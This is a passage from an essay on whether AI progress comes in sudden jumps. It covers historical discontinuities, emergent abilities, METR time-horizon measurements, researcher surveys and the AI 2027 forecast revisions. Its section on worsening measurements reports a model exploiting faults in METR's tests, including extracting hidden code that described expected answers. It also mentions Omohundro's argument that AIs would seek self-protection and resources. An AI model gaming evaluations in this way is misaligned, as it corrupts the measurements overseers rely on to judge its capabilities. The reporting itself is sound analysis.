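A jump can also look smaller when a researcher compares it with a different trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady rate. But the growth of British warships had been accelerating, and if all ships were following that trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. A large advance in AI could likewise look ordinary when compared with a trend that is already speeding up.

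Grace also noticed that jumps often coincide with a lasting change in the pace of progress. Of the fifteen trends that sharply changed speed, fourteen had such a change at the same time as a jump. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress.

### The nuclear chain reaction

Nuclear weapons are the example people most often cite for sudden emergence. In the thousand years before them, the power of explosives per kilogram had doubled about twice. The first nuclear weapons added eleven more doublings, which would have taken over five thousand years at the old pace.

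In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed when he read about the speech in *The Times*. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before. Szilard later recalled realising, as he crossed a street, that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more.

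Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, and the ones he tested failed. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the answer in Berlin when they discovered that neutrons could split uranium. Even then, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant ten per cent. He ran the first reactor less than four years later.

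Until 1940, anyone who read physics journals could follow most of the research on uranium fission. Szilard asked other physicists to keep their measurements secret, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published theirs in April 1939, and about a hundred papers on the subject appeared within a year. American physicists later stopped publishing, and the government took over the work.

In Chicago, Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite in layers and counted neutrons as the pile grew. They used the counts to estimate which layer would make the pile large enough to sustain a chain reaction. When they withdrew the last control rod on 2 December 1942, the reaction sustained itself about where Fermi had calculated. The threshold was sharp, but the team knew in advance roughly where it was. They let the pile run at half a watt.

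The bomb took another two and a half years. Most of the effort went into factories for enriching uranium and making plutonium, and Grace puts the cost of the whole project at about $23 billion in 2018 money. The bomb can't have felt sudden to the people who built those factories. But Harry Truman learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945. German physicists whom the British were holding near Cambridge at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. Stalin was less surprised, because he had spies in the project.

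Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per kilogram, but Grace found that they were not obviously cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction. She considers the cost estimates very uncertain.

She lists several features that might explain the jump: a new source of energy, a huge investment, a threshold in the mechanism, and physicists understanding the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. AI certainly has the investment. Byrnes's theory depends on similarly late understanding, since otherwise somebody would already have found the idea he thinks is missing.

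### Whether AI belongs in this company

AI Impacts looked at two AI trends, and neither jumped much. Computer chess improved so evenly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that convinced many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two trends are too few to establish how often AI makes sudden jumps, and both cover narrow skills.

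*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an argument that general intelligence may itself have a threshold, so that a mind could be like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". Like Byrnes's argument, it relies on the small evolutionary step from chimpanzees to people. That is a single case, and evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability.

I find the Atlantic crossing a better comparison than the bomb.

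AI systems may keep getting faster and cheaper for years while still making enough mistakes that people have to supervise every project. Once mistakes become rare enough, a company could remove the supervisors and would suddenly benefit from all the earlier gains in speed. Someone who tracked both speed and reliability might predict this jump, as with planes and missiles.

### Abilities that seemed to appear all at once

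Wei, Tay and colleagues made the best-known case for sudden jumps in AI in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In the GPT-3 family, for example, arithmetic scores stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then rose sharply. If many abilities behaved like this, a developer could train a slightly bigger model and get an ability it had no reason to expect.

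Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. If a task has ten steps, each equally likely to go right, and a single mistake ruins the answer, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a hundred-step task |
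|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 70% | 3% | practically never |
| 80% | 11% | practically never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that improves from 50 to 70 per cent accuracy per step still scores below 3 per cent on the ten-step test. A smaller improvement, from 80 to 95 per cent per step, raises the score from 11 to 60 per cent.

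To test this explanation, Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, and the jump turned into a fairly smooth rise. They also found that over 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, occurred under two scoring rules, one of which requires an exact match. By choosing a harsh enough scoring rule, they produced similar apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported them.

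Wei and colleagues had already considered this possibility and noticed that a smoother measure of error could improve while the test score stayed flat. So the dispute was partly about what to call a jump. All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes right, because one false step invalidates a proof and one wrong step can make a program delete a customer's files. Smooth improvement in a model's accuracy on each step can therefore suddenly change what people can use it for.

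Later work has complicated the reply. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained many small models at each size, varying only their random starting point. Some learned the task and some didn't, with few in between. The share that learned it rose smoothly with size, but anyone who trained only one model of each size might see a leap. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable curve in only 39 per cent of the cases they checked. Scoring now fairly clearly explains many of the early jumps, but nobody has shown that a developer can reliably predict each new ability.

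Something similar can happen during a single training run, which Power and colleagues called "grokking" in 2022. They trained a small network on a kind of arithmetic, and it soon got every practice example right but failed on new ones. After up to a thousand times more training, it suddenly began to get the new ones right too. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed a similar network and found that it had gradually learned the general method while its test score hardly changed, so a network can make steady progress even when its test score is flat. These were tiny networks learning a single task, so they are weak evidence about a leading model, which learns thousands of things at different times.

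### How long a task AI can complete

Researchers learn little from testing a model on ten-step tasks if it almost always fails or almost always passes them. METR avoids part of this problem by using tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. METR said it focused on task length because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

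If every step of a task is equally likely to fail, a model with 90 per cent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about seven steps. At 99 per cent accuracy it has the same chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, about 693. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer, so steady gains in reliability produce steady growth in task length instead of a sudden jump.

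METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. Researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and read off the point where it crosses 50 per cent.

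If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, a model with a two-hour horizon will complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the AI takes, which is usually several times less than a person would take.

The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025. Over the period up to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At those rates, the horizon grew a little over threefold a year historically and more than sixfold a year in 2025.

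The estimates changed again in January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks. From the new figures, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning, one source of the gains, came to use a sizable part of developers' compute. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had cut their own estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November. That is tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown hasn't appeared yet.

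This is a change of pace, not a jump in AI Impacts' sense. A jump worth ten years of progress at the original rate would require 17 doublings in one release, making the horizon over 100,000 times longer. Greenblatt noted that much larger training runs had produced no very large jumps by August 2025. The most striking case since then is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about eight points higher on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index than its model from two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken around half a year. A later model, Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend.

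No developer has pulled far ahead among the models anyone can test, either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 points on Epoch's public index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. At the pace before 2026, about fifteen points a year, that lead equals less than two months of progress.

AI progress may not have sped up in every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

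### Why the measurements are getting worse

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original trend mostly took people eight hours or less, and soon few were hard enough to challenge leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A test like this can't detect the kind of jump that believers in sudden emergence worry about, because a model ten times better than its predecessor and one a thousand times better would both pass nearly every task.

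The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 minutes to 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through this easier range at roughly the time the trend sped up, so the tasks may explain part of the early acceleration. They can't explain why the fast pace continued afterwards.

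The human times are also uncertain, because some people fail a task and nobody finishes certain others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included these uncertainties in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore more reliable than any claim that a model can do "a week of work". The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

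Models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and handled these attempts.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where one degree is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer. A big leap on one scale can be a small step on another, and we have no true scale to compare them with. This makes it hard to say whether ability itself is jumping. The trend is still useful, since a company cares whether a model can finish a week's work, whatever the proper unit is.

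METR revised its tests again in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Faisal, the best models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, but most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. METR also added a few tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs good enough to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

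Automating AI research depends on judgement as well as coding, but METR has too few judgement tasks to draw a trend through them yet. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80 per cent reliability, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those OpenAI's models complete in the company's own research, and 41 times longer in Google's case. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work.

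### AlphaGo inside and outside the laboratory

METR mostly tests public models and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. Progress can look quite different to people who see every version, most clearly in the case of the board game Go.

Until late 2015, the best Go programs could beat professionals only with a large head start, usually four extra stones. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of those programs, guessed that an even match was perhaps ten years away. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

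Elo ratings measure the strength of chess and Go players, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature* rated Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, at about 1,930 and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at about 3,140. This 1,210-point gap means odds of about a thousand to one, and people outside DeepMind learned of it in a single day.

DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol at about 3,740, which was 600 points higher than the version that had beaten Fan Hui five months earlier. Ten months later, a version called Master rated about 4,860, another 1,120 points higher. AlphaGo gained between 110 and 120 points a month in both periods. If earlier versions had improved at the same pace, AlphaGo would have needed ten or eleven months to get from Crazy Stone's level to the level that beat Fan Hui. These ratings come largely from games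 between programs, which can exaggerate the gaps, and DeepMind didn't publish a month-by-month record. Still, progress inside the company seems to have been fast and fairly even.

Outsiders had some clues. In December 2014, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere published papers showing that neural networks could predict strong players' moves well, and the other main ingredients of AlphaGo were also public. But nobody outside DeepMind knew how far it had got. The earlier programs came from small teams, many of them hobbyists, and DeepMind could overtake them easily because it had far more money and computing power. A jump of this size should be less likely among today's leading AI companies because they have similar budgets and watch one another, though they can't see one another's unreleased models.

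Before his match against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He was judging the program by its games against Fan Hui five months earlier, but by March it would have beaten that earlier version about 97% of the time.

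## Surveys and forecasts, and how past ones turned out

Lee Sedol knew Go about as well as anyone alive, but this didn't help him predict how well a program that was improving every month would play. AI researchers may have the same difficulty with their own field. They know a lot about how today's systems work, but very few have a forecasting record that anyone could check.

### How the large surveys work

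AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 survey, whose 2,778 participants had all recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals.

The organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15 per cent answered. A low response rate matters only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To reduce that risk, the organisers paid respondents and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the final page. Researchers with a first degree from Asia replied at 84 per cent of the average rate, and those who replied expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others. A full response would therefore probably have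 given a slightly earlier date.

People who answered questions about dates each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

### Tasks, occupations and 69 years

Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the answer was 2047. They asked another group the same question about every occupation, and the answer was 2116.

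This gap is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks. The organisers told both groups to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. However, they told only the group asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the group asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right. They also found a gap of more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

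A small change to the form of a question moved the date a long way. When the researchers asked in which year the chance would reach 50 per cent, the answer was 2040, 17 years away. When they named several years and asked for the chance by each one, the answers put the 50 per cent point at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight.

By comparison, the answer to the question about tasks moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time. The wording of a question can thus affect the answer more than an unusually eventful year for the field. The shift is better evidence than either date, because both surveys used the same wording. AI Impacts titled its results from the 2024 round *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so the dates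 seem to have kept getting earlier.

### From 2006 to 2026

In 2006, most AI researchers would have thought all of these dates too early. At a conference that year for the field's fiftieth anniversary, participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and 41 per cent chose "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) report this vote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with their own survey from 2012 and 2013.

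The survey received 170 replies from 549 invitations. But 72 of those replies came from people who had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, and who were more likely than most to think it achievable. At those conferences 65 per cent of the people replied, compared with only 10 per cent of the members of a Greek AI association.

The table compares the dates by which each group saw an even chance of the milestone.

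| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of experts, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Every task | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | 93 |
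| Expert panel, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if it comes this century | 2050 | 24 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 | 21 |

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also questions superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Its milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

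Quoting 2050 as the panel's best guess overstates the experts' confidence, because that date assumes the milestone comes before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. On that assumption, the panel puts a quarter of the probability before 2039, half before 2050 and three-quarters before 2065. Multiplying by 80 per cent gives an overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039 and about 40 per cent by 2050, rising to 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

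Wording is a problem here too, because the milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panel agree that it has been. Panel members are therefore predicting one another's opinions as well as the technology. A similar question, about rapid progress, led the institute to misdescribe the answers in its first report on the panel. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project, pointed out the error, and the institute corrected both the report and the post.

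Other kinds of forecast tend to give earlier dates. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. People inside AI companies expect even faster progress. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91 per cent of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. Staff can see unreleased models, which is a good reason to take their views seriously. But people who expect little from AI are less likely to take a job at Anthropic, so the results partly reflect who chooses to work there.

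### What researchers expect to happen afterwards

Surveys have also asked about the speed of takeoff. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that, once machines could do most jobs as well as a typical person, there would soon be machines that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. The median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. The groups surveyed differed much more about the longer period. People from the Oxford conferences gave 90 per cent, while the 29 who responded out of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave 50.

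AI Impacts has asked similar questions since 2016, and the answers have hardly changed.

| After machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |

Researchers thus give a very fast takeoff a low but far from negligible chance. They consider a dramatic speed-up in technology more likely than vastly superhuman AI, which makes sense if huge numbers of merely competent systems could do a lot of research. Grace and colleagues also described to respondents the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and, in under five years, makes technological progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent gave the argument "about an even chance" of being broadly correct.

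Between 2016 and 2023 the expected date moved 14 years earlier, but these answers about speed stayed almost the same. Perhaps researchers learned a lot about the date but nothing about the speed, since no one has yet seen a takeoff. Or perhaps many of them had no settled view and chose a round number that sounded cautious. Fewer than 400 people answered each question in any year. The questions also cover only speed, so the answers don't show whether researchers expect one developer to be far ahead.

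### Sorting old predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, looked at how forecasts of this kind had fared. They counted any statement about future AI that evidence could prove wrong, and sorted these statements into four types:

- **Dates and outcomes**, such as a machine passing Turing's test by 2000.
- **Scenarios**, which say what follows if something happens. One example is that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy.
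- **Plans**, which say that a particular method will work, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer.
- **Issues**, meaning claims about obstacles or general features of AI, including claims that it is impossible.

They also recorded how people had reached each prediction. Some used a causal model, and others extended a trend or compared AI with similar cases. Many relied on philosophical argument or plain judgement.

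Forecasts of when AI would arrive did worst. Two researchers collected 257 predictions made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'. Over a third of all the dated predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet arrived.

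The newest panel also fits this pattern, since its experts' date was 24 years away and its superforecasters' date was 21. Those dates could still be right, because any correct date is twenty-odd years away at some point. But a date that far off is also a comfortable choice for someone who doesn't know, because it is near enough to interest people and nobody can check it soon.

### Five famous cases

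Armstrong and colleagues then studied five predictions closely. One came from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems by the end of the summer. The proposal divided the work into parts, built on earlier results and came from people who had designed real computers. Armstrong and colleagues think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, but it was wrong by decades.

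Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. He had no technical background in the field, but he correctly predicted that early successes would give way to disappointment and that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. He went too far when he suggested that digital computers might be near their limit. A sensible reader at the time would have been misled by trusting the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

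The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended trends in computing to make many predictions for 2009 in a book published ten years earlier. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. That is a fairly good record for such specific claims, but Kurzweil, who gave himself 102 out of 108, seems to have overrated it.

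The remaining two cases made no prediction about dates. Searle's argument that a program can't understand anything doesn't limit what a program can do, but Armstrong and colleagues drew testable claims from the intuitions behind it. One was that the AI of his time, which manipulated symbols with labels such as "red" and "block", would fail because the labels gave the machine no grasp of the things themselves, and that approach did decline. Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and gather resources. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was well supported as a warning about what could happen, but that showing it was likely would require more assumptions.

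### When expert judgement works

Credentials didn't help in the Dartmouth case because the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task, according to research by the psychologist James Shanteau. Experts do well when what they are judging stays the same, the task repeats, and they soon learn whether they were right. It also helps if they agree about what they are looking at and can divide the problem into parts. People predicting the arrival of strong AI have almost none of these advantages. Strong AI will arrive only once, nobody agrees on its definition, and most forecasters have never reached the date of one of their long-range predictions. Armstrong and colleagues found only one clear advantage, which is that everyone expects errors.

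A forecaster can improve some of these conditions by building a model, which splits the forecast into parts that other people can argue about separately. Armstrong and colleagues found predictions from models more reliable than predictions from intuition alone. Forecasters can also get the missing feedback by predicting test scores or company revenue no more than a year or two ahead.

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted events related to AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

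### Eighteen months in which nearly everyone was too slow

The recent record on AI alone is worse, and forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what had happened by October. He had made some of his forecasts as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

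| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
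| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical forecaster underestimated the results by even more than he did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated them the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

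Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey thought it would take until about 2054 for AI to first solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. These are famous open questions, each with a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years early. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

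Todd traces his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. A score that doubles every six months rises from 2 per cent to 32 in two years, but someone who sees the first rise and expects two more points every six months will predict 10 per cent.

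Todd's comparison probably overstates how slow the forecasts were, because he made it in October 2026, with two months of the year left. He could already count an end-of-year forecast as too slow if AI had beaten it, but he couldn't yet count any as too fast. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. Several of the forecasts also depend on the same trend in programming and mathematics, so they provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

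Even so, some of the misses are too large for a few more months to matter. The panel has also kept making the same mistake. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its experts predicted that the longest task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or total output by now, and there hasn't been one. People who doubted that AI would soon transform daily life were also right, though some were badly wrong about what it could do.

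### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project provides the most detailed public record of forecasters changing their minds. In April 2025 its researchers published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The story followed the path they thought most likely, but its dates were earlier than their median forecast, which gave even odds of events happening sooner or later. People often treated the story as a firm prediction.

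The story contained many numbers that could be checked later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable trends were moving at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified was behind, at 74.5 per cent in the middle of 2025 instead of 85. AI was also helping programmers less than Lifland and Kokotajlo had assumed, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was already helping when they wrote the story.

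In the story, programming is automated about 21 months after publication and superintelligence arrives about 33 months after it. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, those become 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected chips and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent of the story's.

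Their own forecasts moved later and then earlier:

| When | What they expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the story, full automation of programming and then superintelligence during 2027 |
| January 2026 | Median for full automation of programming: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | The same milestone: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April. Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher an even chance before 2029 |
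| November 2026 | All of them expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The April change came partly from new measurements and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need to complete tasks about three years long, 80 per cent of the time, before a company could do without human programmers. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings in task length, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, this change alone brought the date forward by more than six months.

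In August the team reported that its dates had hardly changed, but that better evidence and modelling had made it "somewhat more confident" in them. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent.

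They now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks will arrive before 2028. They calculate that AI is already speeding up research by as much as the *AI 2027* story had it doing five months later. Todd cites their August estimate that events overall had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story. These can both be true, because the August estimate describes how far AI has come rather than how much it is speeding up further work.

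### Bad forecasting or proper updating

A forecaster is right to change a date in response to evidence. The usual test of a revision is whether anyone could have predicted its direction. A forecaster who gives something a 50 per cent chance today and expects to say 70 per cent next month should say 70 per cent now.

By that test, forecasters as a group look somewhat suspicious. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked several well-known people and found that they moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. But they were all reacting to the same news, which makes a run of changes in one direction less surprising. Nobody could have used the pattern to make better forecasts without knowing in advance when the direction would change.

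The 4 per cent forecast is harder to excuse, though it isn't damning by itself, since events that good forecasters give a 4 per cent chance still happen about once in 25 times. It is more worrying that the team had become more confident shortly beforehand. Its three methods agreed, but all were based on trends, so their agreement couldn't show whether the trend would change. The team should have spread its forecasts more widely, with more weight on both very early and very late dates.

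Whether the team then changed its forecast too much depends on how much it should trust METR's estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4 per cent chance that AI is speeding up progress this much, and an evaluator then reports that it is. If the evaluator would report this 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 10 per cent of the time when it was false, the forecaster should raise that chance to only 25 per cent. If the evaluator would report it just 2 per cent of the time when it was false, the chance would be a little over 60 per cent. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's share of the speed-up would multiply progress by only about 1.2.

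Lifland and colleagues had other evidence as well, including the fraction of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated. They tried several simple methods, most of which gave dates between July and December 2027. One, based on how much faster researchers say AI makes their work, gave mid-2028. But METR's report influenced them most, and they published in a hurry because they considered the matter urgent. They looked for the cause of their model's recent error but reached no firm conclusion, so a new forecast from it deserves a wide margin of error.

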